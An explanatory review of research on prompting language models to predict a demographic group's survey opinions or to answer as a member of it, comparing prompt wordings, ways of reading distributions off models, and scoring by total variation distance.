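# Asking a language model to predict a group's opinions or to answer as one of its members

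## The two instructions and how their answers are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human-written text, much of which expresses opinions. Political scientists, pollsters and market researchers have therefore begun to use these models to estimate what groups of people think, either to prepare surveys or to replace them. They ask the model what members of a group think, or they tell it to answer the survey question as a member of that group. The two instructions often produce different answers, even though they seem interchangeable.

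Take a question from a cross-national survey: is sex between unmarried adults morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue, or does it depend on the situation? A researcher can put it to a model in three forms:

- the bare question, which asks for the model's own view;
- "How would someone from Russia answer the following question?", and then the question;
- "You are a 45-year-old man living in Russia. Answer the following question", and then the question.

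Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tried the bare question and the question about a Russian on a model trained by the AI company Anthropic. For the bare question, the model put 67.3% of its probability on "depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", and its written reply added that an AI system has no personal beliefs on such matters. For the question about a Russian, it put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Real Russians were much more divided, with about 31% choosing "unacceptable" and 42.1% choosing "acceptable". The study did not test an instruction to answer as the Russian, which would call for a first-person reply giving one man's opinion.

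So asking about a group does not guarantee a good estimate of its opinions. The estimate also depends on how researchers get percentages out of the model. Many studies change the instruction and the measurement method at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in the results.

### Definitions and borderline cases

A perspective-taking prompt is an instruction to say what a person or group would think or answer. Persona adoption is an instruction to be a described person and answer in that person's voice. A rough way to tell them apart is to expand the reply into a full sentence, which would be "they would say yes" for perspective-taking and "I say yes" for persona adoption.

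A survey can refute a prediction about the group, such as "Sixty-two per cent of nurses would say yes." A single "yes" from an imaginary nurse makes no claim about nurses in general, since plenty of real nurses say yes and plenty say no, so researchers must collect and count many such answers before comparing them with a survey.

Both methods try to recover the response distribution, meaning the share of a group that chooses each answer to a survey question. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives an example from the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation. Pew asked how important belief in God is for being a good and moral person, and 54.8% of respondents called it important while 45.2% did not. A model that replies "important" gives the majority answer but leaves out the views of nearly half the respondents.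 A perspective-taking prompt that asks for percentages counts as a distribution prompt.

Real prompts can mix the two instructions. In "Answer as a typical nurse would", "answer as" suggests persona adoption and "would" suggests prediction. If the reply is a paragraph, its pronouns will usually show which one the model did, but a single letter from a multiple-choice list will not. On the wording alone, this is probably persona adoption, because the model has to supply the nurse's answer and not a report on nurses. The word "typical" is a bigger problem than this ambiguity. If 60% of nurses favour a policy, the typical nurse favours it, so a model that answers "favour" a hundred times out of a hundred has done what the prompt asked, but its answers are useless as a sample of nurses because they leave out the other 40%.

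Meister and colleagues used the instruction "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats" and called it persona steering. A group has no single voice, so the instruction is not quite persona adoption, and its meaning depends on the rest of the prompt. When they also asked for percentages, the model was describing Democrats, and the combination works as a distribution prompt. When they asked for one answer option instead, the model came closer to playing a Democrat. Some of their persona steering results are therefore about perspective-taking.

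The opposite mismatch occurs in Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They describe one of their two methods as having the model answer as if it belonged to the group, but in the prompt they ask it to "represent the opinion of an individual selected at random" from a group such as conservative white women, and then to report the score "the individual would select". The prompt is in the third person throughout, so by the definitions above it is a perspective-taking prompt about one person. When they compare this method with a distribution prompt, they are testing one answer per call against a stated distribution, not speaking as someone against speaking about them.

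A prompt can contain both instructions. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) opened every prompt by telling the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses, and then described the respondent. The model adopts the persona of an expert but also takes the perspective of a voter, so this counts as perspective-taking for the purpose of simulating the voter.

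Labels in the literature are thus a poor guide to which instruction a study used, and readers usually need to check the prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, extracted the prompts from 47 papers and found that some start with "You are a…" and others with "Think of a…". Both kinds of study were presented as simulations of the same sort of respondent.

### The founding papers

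The use of a model in place of survey participants goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of a set of real participants in US surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, continued the text, and they treated the continuation as that person's answer. They called the set of answers a silicon sample.

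People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model given no backstory reflects the wrong mix of people. If B is a person's background and V is their vote, the model produces votes according to P(V|B) × P(B), where P(B) is the mix of backgrounds in its training text. Argyle and colleagues used backstories to replace that mix with the one in a nationally representative survey. This correction works only if the model has P(V|B) right, meaning that for a given background it produces each vote as often as real people with that background do.

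They were looking for what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in human subgroups. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each US party. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had actually written. This is decent evidence that the words were plausible, but little evidence of whether the model produced each opinion at the right rate. Later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found fidelity for some outcomes and distortion of groups for others.

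Each of these model calls is a simulated respondent, meaning that the model is given a description of a person and the researcher treats its answer as a survey answer. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, also call simulated respondents "AI surrogates" and "silicon samples", and reserve "digital twin" for a simulation built from one individual's past survey answers or interviews. They describe the common approach as giving the model a set of characteristics and asking it to predict how this type of person would respond, which is perspective-taking. A simulated respondent can therefore come from either instruction.

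Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, supplied the benchmark that most later work uses. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, and the response distributions of 60 US demographic groups. To steer a model towards a group, they gave the group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, described it in a short free-text biography, or used an instruction such as "pretend you are a Democrat". For each question, they scored whichever of the three had worked best. This was a reasonable way to find out how far steering could go, but their headline steering figures don't separate the effects of the three wordings.

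OpinionQA covers only the United States and is only in English. Its questions are also old enough that current models may have been trained on the published results. Ahnert and colleagues raised the same concern about older election surveys, so they added the 2025 German federal election to their tests, because the models they used had mostly finished training before it took place.

The paper by Durmus and colleagues, where this section's example began, is an early landmark in perspective-taking prompts. They assembled 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and prefixed them with "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" for six countries. They said they did this partly to expose stereotypes, by measuring what the model associated with a country's name, and they were not proposing the prompt as a polling method.

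### Three ways of reading a distribution off a model

The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. Today's widely used chatbots have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Researchers use the term loosely. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any alignment-related training after pretraining, including methods that reward the model for replies that people prefer. A tuned model with no persona answers as its default assistant, the character that disclaimed personal beliefs when asked the bare question about unmarried adults.

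The simplest way to get a distribution from a tuned model is to ask for percentages. The prompt names the group, gives the question and its options, and asks for a percentage for each option, often in a fixed format that a program can read. One call yields the whole distribution. The model writes these percentages as text, so they won't necessarily match the distribution of its answers if it answered the question many times.

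Alternatively, the researcher can collect repeated single answers and count them. Gong and colleagues made 20 identical calls for each of 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, or 33,600 calls in total. When the prompts are identical, the answers vary only through chance in the model's output. Other studies describe a different person in each call, so some of the variety can come from the descriptions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put each question to 100 personas, whose race, sex, age, education, income and party they drew from the joint distribution in a Pew survey. Meister and colleagues tried a compromise, in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply.

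In the remaining method, the researcher ignores the model's reply and uses the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the options are labeled A and B, the researcher looks up the probability of each letter where the answer should start, then rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model gives A 0.54, B 0.36, and all other tokens together 0.10. Dividing the probabilities of A and B by their total, 0.90, gives 60% and 40%. Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. both used this method.

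If the reply starts with the answer letter and the researcher samples at the ordinary setting (a "temperature" of 1), each call is a draw from exactly these probabilities. Over a very large number of calls, the share giving each answer would closely match its probability. Percentages that the model states in its reply need not match those shares.

Token probabilities have practical drawbacks. Some companies do not release them, and Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so the probability of an unpopular answer can be missing. A tuned model may also start its reply with "My answer is", in which case the first token does not indicate which answer it chose.

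Either instruction can go with any of the three readings, but in practice researchers pair perspective-taking with stated percentages and persona adoption with repeated answers. Studies usually find that models describe a distribution more accurately than they reproduce it answer by answer, but most of these comparisons change both the instruction and the reading. Comparisons between models can have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models and stated percentages from tuned ones. They had evidence that stated percentages worked better for the tuned models, but a gap between a base model and its tuned version on their benchmark still reflects the change in measurement as well as the change in training.

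### Total variation distance

Once there are two distributions, one from people and one from a model, the most common score in this field is total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For a human distribution P and a model distribution Q over the answer options i,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all. The score is also the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. The formula includes the half because it would otherwise count each of these respondents twice, as a surplus on one option and a shortage on another.

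Suppose a group splits 60/40 in favour of a policy. A distribution prompt returns 62/38, but 100 simulated respondents, each answering as a member of the group, all choose "favour".

| | Real group | Stated percentages | Difference | 100 persona answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Oppose | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Total variation distance | | | 0.02 | | 0.40 |

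Each of the 100 persona answers is one a member of the group could give, and the majority answer matches the group's. The sample still scores 0.40 because no answer opposes the policy, while 40% of the group does. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, since 100 real members drawn at random would miss the 60/40 split by about four people on average, for a score near 0.04.

A blind guess of 50/50 scores 0.10 here, which is better than the persona sample. But the ranking depends on how evenly people split on the question. When all the persona answers land on the majority option, the score equals the share of people who chose something else. On a question that splits 95/5, such a sample scores 0.05 and the blind guess scores 0.45. A study with many near-unanimous questions will therefore make persona samples look good.

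Hu and colleagues include the comparison with guessing in their score, 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)), where U spreads the answers evenly over the options. In the example, the stated percentages get 80 and the persona answers get −300. The score is unstable on closely divided questions. If the group splits 51/49, a stated 53/47 is off by two points, as before, but scores −100.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" and a model that always picks "not at all" both score 1, although the first is much closer. Santurkar and colleagues objected to this and used the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far along the scale the answers have to move. On a four-point scale, dividing by the maximum distance gives the first model a score of 1/3 and the second a score of 1. This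 rescaled distance equals total variation when there are only two options, but the two can differ a lot when there are more. Durmus and colleagues used another measure, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

Meister and colleagues preferred total variation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard alternative, because the divergence becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an option that even a few people chose. In their example, the human distribution is 60/35/5 and the model's is 60/40/0. The total variation distance is 0.05, which is sensible because the two distributions are nearly the same.

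A single distance does not show the direction of an error. If a group splits 60/40, estimates of 80/20 and 40/60 both score 0.20, but the first exaggerates the majority and the second reverses it. Partly for this reason, researchers who study caricature, a portrayal in which group membership determines opinions more than it does among real members, use additional measures. The distance also does not show whether the right respondents gave each answer. If 60 of 100 simulated respondents favour the policy, the score is 0 even if many of those 60 have real counterparts who oppose it.

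## Whether second-person or third-person wording matters

The prompts "What percentage of nurses would say yes?" and "You are a nurse. Do you say yes?" differ in more than their pronouns, so if a model does better with one of them, the pronoun may not have contributed. At least four features tend to change together, although a researcher could change each one separately.

| Feature | Usual in a perspective-taking prompt | Usual in persona adoption | A change to this feature alone |
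|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical person | "she" or "they" | "you" | "How would she answer?" becomes "How would you answer?" |
| Whom the prompt describes | a whole group | one person | "nurses" becomes "a nurse" |
| Form of the answer | percentages | one option | "Give a percentage for each option" becomes "Choose one option" |
| How the prompt conveys identity | a group label | a label, a biography, a name or earlier answers | "a Hispanic woman" becomes "Ms. Garcia" |

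The two instructions differ by definition only in grammatical person. The other three differences come from common research practice. To isolate the effect of grammatical person, an experiment has to describe one individual and ask for one answer in both conditions. Several studies do roughly this, but they cannot show whether stated percentages are more accurate than a collection of persona answers, because neither condition asks for percentages.

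Many researchers call the "you" wording first-person because the reply says "I", but this section calls it second-person because the prompt says "you". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks*, use "third-person perspective" for a different method, in which the model simulates a discussion among several agents and then summarizes it. A prompt can also address the model as "you" while giving the identity to someone else, such as the user. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) has separate conditions for telling the model that its user comes from a country, asking it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict such a person's answer.

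### Nine ways of describing the same person

Lutz and colleagues ran the most thorough test with demographic identities. Of the 47 papers they reviewed, 30 used direct wording such as "You are a…", 14 used the third person and 4 used an interview format, with some papers using more than one. They turned these into three formats:

- direct: "You are a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S.";
- third person: "Think of a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S.", followed by a question about her;
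- interview: a short transcript in which an interviewee has already stated her gender, race and country, and which the model continues as the interviewee.

They combined each format with three ways of conveying race and gender: an explicit phrase ("a Hispanic woman"), a structured list of categories ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), and a title and surname alone ("Ms. Garcia"). They tested the resulting nine prompt types on five open-weight, instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The 15 groups crossed five racial or ethnic categories with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person). For each combination, the models wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. For eight of the groups, the models also answered 100 questions from OpinionQA, the Pew-based dataset.

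Lutz and colleagues measured stereotyping in the free text by counting marked words, a method that Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. The name comes from sociolinguistics, where a dominant group is the unmarked default and speakers mark other groups with extra description. The researchers first deleted any names, pronouns and demographic terms that the model had copied from the prompt. They then compared the texts written for a group with those written for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender) and listed every word that occurred significantly more often in the group's texts. The score is the number of words on that list. For Black women the list included "strength", "resilience" and "ancestors". For Asian women it included "petite" and "delicate", and for Hispanic men it included "salsa".

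A long list means that the model uses a distinct vocabulary to describe a group. Not every word on the list is a stereotype, and the count doesn't measure how demeaning the words are. The method also assumes that self-descriptions should not differ much by race or gender. Lutz and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be distinguished by race or gender alone.

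They then measured how unequally the models treated the groups by taking the standard deviation of the marked-word counts across groups. The table gives the estimated change in that standard deviation. The third-person and interview rows show the change from direct wording, and the name row shows the change from an explicit phrase. Negative numbers mean smaller disparities.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | OLMo 32B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 27B |
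|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third person | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Interview | −5.3 | −2.9 | −4.9 | −2.6 | −10.0 |
| Name | −5.9 | −3.2 | −7.3 | −3.5 | −11.4 |

None of the third-person effects is statistically significant, while all of the interview and name effects are. Nine prompt types, two phrasings and two writing tasks give only 36 values per model, so a null result would not mean much by itself. But even the largest third-person effect, 0.9 words, is smaller than the smallest interview effect, 2.6 words.

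The marked-word counts follow much the same pattern as their spread across groups. Third-person wording added about 1.5 marked words in Llama 8B, removed about 1.0 in OLMo 7B, and had no significant effect in the other three models. The interview format removed between 3.5 and 15.3 marked words. Third-person wording also made the texts within a group slightly more alike in three of the five models, but this effect was much smaller than the gain in variety from using names.

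On the survey questions, third-person wording brought Llama 8B closer to real opinion by 0.005 on the Wasserstein scale and took OLMo 7B, whose average distance was about 0.13, further away by 0.007. Lutz and colleagues also wrote each prompt in two phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as", and switching between them changed OLMo 32B's distance by 0.006. The pronoun therefore mattered about as much as a minor change in phrasing. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also found that rewording the instruction that tells the model to answer in line with a persona had only a modest effect on error.

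The advantages of interviews and names need some qualification. Models refused or described themselves as an AI more often with the interview format, and for some combinations Gemma did so in every self-description. Lutz and colleagues excluded these texts. A significance test finds fewer marked words when it has fewer texts, so Gemma's improvement may be partly an artefact. The exclusions can't fully explain the improvements, because Llama 70B and both OLMo models also improved and broke role in at most 2.4% of texts.

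Names have a different weakness, because the model may not recognise the identity they are meant to signal. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A model that misses the identity has little opportunity to stereotype it. Names improved the survey answers of one model, worsened those of another and left three unchanged. The interview format improved survey answers in four of the five models, so it is the better-supported recommendation.

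Grammatical person had large effects on one outcome, the language of the response, but the averages hide them. Although every prompt was in English, models sometimes wrote the self-descriptions of Hispanic people in another language. When the prompt explicitly used the word "Hispanic", changing "You are" to "Think of" raised the share of such texts from 36.5% to 69.5% in Gemma and lowered it from 31.0% to 3.8% in OLMo 7B.

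The contrast in this experiment was also fairly mild. After "Think of a Hispanic woman", the prompt asked how she would describe herself and told the model to reply only with the self-description, so the model had to compose her words under either instruction. Asking for someone else's description of her would have been a stronger test of speaking about a person, but it would also have changed the task.

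### Moral profiles

Grammatical person had more effect when the prompt described someone's values. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a moral profile and then the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions place a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The profile was a set of answers to a moral questionnaire that endorsed a value, such as utilitarianism (judging acts by their overall benefit), in one version and rejected it in the other. They measured the shift as the straight-line distance between the two positions on the compass, averaged over the models.

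The second-person prompt presented the questionnaire answers as "your responses" and asked the model for its answers to the test. The third-person prompt presented them as a person's responses and asked the model to predict that person's answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried replacing the questionnaire with a plain statement that "You strongly endorse" or "You strongly reject" the value.

| Value in the profile | Questionnaire, "your responses" | Questionnaire, a person's responses | Plain statement, "You strongly endorse/reject" |
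|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 3.67 | 5.37 | 3.31 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 3.07 | 2.60 | 4.01 |
| Care | 7.92 | 8.59 | 9.64 |
| Fairness | 8.62 | 8.65 | 8.87 |
| Loyalty | 6.16 | 7.28 | 8.98 |
| Authority | 7.61 | 8.55 | 9.89 |
| Purity | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.50 |

Third-person wording had its largest effect on the utilitarian shift, which it increased by 46%. It increased the shifts for loyalty, authority, purity and care by only 8% to 18%, barely changed the shift for fairness, and reduced the shift for deontology by 15%.

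The last column makes it harder to attribute the effect to the pronoun. The plain statement is in the second person, but it produced a larger shift than the third-person questionnaire for every value except utilitarianism. For those six values, changing how the prompt conveyed identity, from a questionnaire to a plain statement, made more difference than changing "your" to "a person's".

A larger shift can also be less accurate. Yuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, sorted them by their own moral answers, and compared 30 who endorsed each value with 30 who rejected it. People who endorsed utilitarianism were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who rejected it. The models moved 2.4 and 2.0 points with second-person wording and 2.8 points on both axes with third-person wording, so third-person wording took them further from the human difference. For deontology,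 it brought them closer. The comparison is rough because participants counted as endorsing a value if they agreed with most of the relevant items, while the models were told to endorse or reject it outright.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that third-person wording ("a person's responses") shifts the answers more because second-person wording lets the model's own default values influence the answer. They had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how much the short reason given with each answer relied on the value in the profile. Ratings were higher in the third person for five of the seven values, including utilitarianism (4.3, against 3.3 in the second person), and lower for deontology and fairness. This evidence is suggestive at best, particularly because GPT-4o was also one of the models tested.

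### Characters in a dilemma

The two wordings match more closely in *CLASH*, a benchmark of moral dilemmas by Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025). It contains 345 difficult situations from medicine, business, journalism and government. Each comes with a set of short descriptions of a "Character A", such as a clinician who puts the trust of existing patients above wider access to treatment. The model has to say whether this character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". The description determines the correct answer, and people who checked the dataset agreed with one another almost perfectly.

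Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly with a second-person question. The standard question begins "From Character A's perspective", while the second-person version begins "Suppose you are Character A" and asks whether the action would be acceptable "to you". Both describe the character in the third person, so very little changes apart from the pronoun and the instruction to imagine being the character.

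Lee and colleagues also looked at how easily a description could steer a model towards one value when it conflicted with another. For example, a model's choices between safety and self-esteem can be scored from 0 (always favours safety) to 1 (always favours self-esteem). If the model scores 0.6 with no character description and 0.15 after reading about a character who puts safety first, it has moved 0.45 out of a possible 0.6, a steerability of 0.75. For most pairs of values, steerability was higher with the third-person question. Steering towards safety over self-esteem was an exception, and worked better in the second person. They think this is because training had already emphasised safety, so speaking for itself and speaking for the character would both lead the model to favour safety.

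Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the best evidence that grammatical person can matter by itself. But it tests whether a model can apply priorities stated in the prompt. A survey simulation gives the model a label such as "Hispanic woman" and depends on what the model already associates with that label. Better performance on Character A would therefore not guarantee better estimates of what Hispanic women think.

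### Taking a side in a quarrel

A model that speaks as a person can also take on that person's interests. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 131 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model rated blame from 1 (the narrator is clearly at fault) to 5 (the others are). The researchers chose disputes on which human opinion was evenly divided, with an average rating of 3.

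| Position given to the model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the dispute | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever party they spoke as. Each model's average differed by about 1.5 points between speaking as the narrator and speaking as the opponent. This effect is too large to be explained by the layout of the question, since reversing the order of the two parties moved GPT-4o's average by only 0.13 and Llama's by 0.34.

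Pronouns cannot explain the main result, although Liu and colleagues describe their experiment as a comparison of third-person and first-person perspectives. The narrator and opponent prompts both contain the words "Imagine that you are", yet they produced the two most different sets of answers. The outsider in the "third-person" condition was also a persona, since the system prompt gave the model an age, a nationality, a political ideology and other traits. All three conditions are therefore persona adoption by the definitions used here, and they differ in whether the persona has something at stake.

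This matters for surveys about conflicts of interest, such as one asking a simulated landlord about rent control. Real landlords also have a stake in the answer, so a shift towards self-interest could make the simulation more accurate or make it too self-interested. Liu and colleagues had no ratings from people who had imagined themselves in the two roles, so their result does not show which is more likely.

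### An earlier warning

Early work gave researchers reason to expect mixed results. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) compared second-person and third-person prompts on 16 models, using questionnaires on personal values, cultural values and personality. The second-person prompt began "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to" a given value, and the third-person prompt introduced "answers from a person" who did so. They also varied whether the instruction went into the system message, which sets up a chatbot's behaviour, or into the user's message.

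Each prompt's score was the model's average on the values the prompt was meant to induce, minus its average on the remaining values, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. No wording consistently scored highest. With the instruction in the user's message, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.552 in the second person and 0.450 in the third on personal values. On personality, it scored higher in the third person (0.332) than in the second (0.264). Many of the weaker models scored close to zero whatever the wording.

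The same paper gives a reason to distrust any comparison based on a single pair of prompts. Kovač and colleagues placed a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music before each question and found that the choice of music significantly changed ChatGPT's scores on nine of ten personal values. If an irrelevant paragraph about jazz or gospel can change the scores, two prompts that differ in their pronouns will often give different answers too, even if the pronoun has no systematic effect. Testing several phrasings of each instruction, as Lutz and colleagues did, helps guard against mistaking this variation for an effect of the pronoun.

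### Why the findings can all be true

These studies assigned the models different kinds of identity. "A Hispanic woman" gives little information about how someone would describe herself or what she thinks of a policy, and replacing "she" with "you" adds none. A moral profile or a description of Character A specifies values that bear directly on the answer and may conflict with those the model acquired in training. If a model addressed as "you" still draws on some of the default assistant's values, the pronoun should matter mostly where those values conflict with the assigned ones. This possibility also bears on the safety of role-play, and it would fit the small effects for demographic labels, the lower accuracy on second-person dilemmas, and the exception for safety.

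This explanation fits the political results less well. "You strongly endorse" is also addressed to the model, yet it produced some of the largest shifts. Perhaps the default assistant has less influence on the answers when the prompt names a value outright than when it lists questionnaire answers, but that would not explain why utilitarianism didn't follow the same pattern.

The studies also measured different things. A marked-word count compares one group's texts with another's. If third-person wording made every self-description more formal, the count could stay the same because the change would affect all groups equally. The political shift compares two opposite profiles, so it would reflect a change in how strongly a model applies them, whether or not real people's politics depend on their morals to that degree. Third-person wording could therefore leave stereotypes unchanged and still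 make a model follow a stated set of values more closely. It also doesn't solve the separate problem of repeated persona answers concentrating on one option.

Current evidence gives little reason to expect that changing "you" to "she" will make much difference in demographic survey simulations, and somewhat more reason to change how the prompt conveys the identity. When a prompt spells out a person's values and the model is meant to apply them faithfully, the third person is probably safer.

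Several results still have no good explanation. Yuan and colleagues say the results for deontology were weak and inconsistent because it is a collection of different duties, which a short questionnaire represents badly. That could explain noisy answers, but not why third-person wording made the shift smaller. It is also unclear why the same change of wording made Gemma switch languages more often and OLMo 7B less often. An experiment could test the explanation based on conflicting values by trying every combination of grammatical person and kind of identity on the same models with the same questions. None of these studies did that, and the newest model in any of them is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

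## Accuracy about groups: stated percentages or collected persona answers

The form of the answer usually makes a large difference to how well a model answers for a demographic group, while changing "you" to "she" in the prompt makes little difference. When researchers ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option, its estimates tend to be closer to real survey results than a tally of answers it gives one at a time. However, part of this advantage comes from how studies collect the single answers, and accurate percentages do not always mean that the model knows much about the group.

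### One instruction, three readings

Meister and colleagues made the first careful comparison. They kept the description of the group fixed and changed only how they obtained the distribution. Their benchmark combined three datasets:

- 100 OpinionQA questions on which US groups often disagree, with the real answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people;
- 100 questions from the cross-national collection by Durmus and colleagues, chosen for large disagreements between countries;
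- a new set of book ratings, in which 346 people each said how likely they were to read 26 books from a pool of 235.

Each prompt contained either a bare instruction to simulate the group, or the same instruction plus five similar questions and the group's real percentages on them. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers (lower is better), averaged over the datasets and both kinds of prompt.

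| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Answer-option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate method for every model. Answer-option probabilities, which most earlier work had relied on, were less accurate than spreading the answers evenly over the options, which scored 0.363.

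Meister and colleagues called the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. "Knowledge" is what the model can state about a distribution, and "simulation" is the sample it can produce from that distribution:

gap = TV(30 answers) / TV(stated percentages) − 1

The gap for GPT-4 is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or about 21%. It is 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Opus. Because the gap is a ratio, a model can have a large gap without being an unusually bad sampler. Opus and GPT-3.5 produced samples of similar quality, and Opus has the larger gap mainly because its stated percentages were better.

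Some of the gap is sampling noise. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 random draws from the real human distribution would score 0.115, whereas perfect stated percentages would score 0. If this noise combines with a model's other errors as independent errors usually do (as the square root of the sum of their squares), a GPT-3.5 that sampled faithfully from its own stated percentages would score about 0.31, close to its actual score of 0.318. On this rough estimate, noise accounts for most of GPT-3.5's gap, about half of GPT-4's and a little over a quarter of Opus's. The headline percentages therefore overstate the gap, although the stronger models do have a real one.

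Sampling noise can't explain the poor answer-option probabilities, because they are read directly from the model, without sampling. The GPT models' probabilities were mostly too confident. When Meister and colleagues flattened them with a temperature adjustment, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296, almost level with GPT-3.5's stated percentages. Llama's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469 with the same adjustment.

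These distances are still large. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.229 is an error of about 23 percentage points. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for the US opinion questions and the books. The workers' distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. The best models were therefore better than ordinary people at guessing what others think, but this is a weak standard because people are poor judges of what the opposing party believes. As Meister and colleagues point out, basing a social science survey on participants' guesses about everyone else would be highly questionable.

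The results show that how a prediction is read from the model's output matters when the instruction stays the same. They are little evidence about persona adoption, because every prompt asked for a group's answers.

### One answer per call

Most researchers who simulate respondents make a separate call to the model for each answer. Gong and colleagues compared that procedure with a distribution prompt on a much larger set of political questions. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five categories), gender (two) and race (white or non-white). They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI.

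The comparison used 20 single answers and one set of stated percentages for each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Both prompts asked for a one-sentence justification before the answer, so a chance to reason first does not explain the difference.

| What they compared with the survey | Cases in which stated percentages were closer | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | 1,299 of 1,680 (77%) | 0.107 |
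| The mean answer | 1,222 of 1,680 (73%) | 0.104 |

The distances for the whole distribution are Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 1. Stated percentages were on average about 0.09 from the survey, and the single answers were roughly twice as far from it.

The second row shows that the simulated respondents in this study also got the average wrong. When all 20 answers are the majority option, the average moves towards that option. This matters because researchers sometimes hope that simulated respondents will get the average right even if they vary too little.

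The single answers varied much less than the real answers, with a standard deviation that was 0.423 lower on average. For comparison, the standard deviation on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 0.5. In many cases the model gave the same answer in all 20 calls. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, by 0.042.

Single answers were more accurate than stated percentages in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous, because the percentages tend to overstate the minority's share in such groups. A researcher who already expects near-unanimity has some reason to prefer single answers, but also less need to simulate the group.

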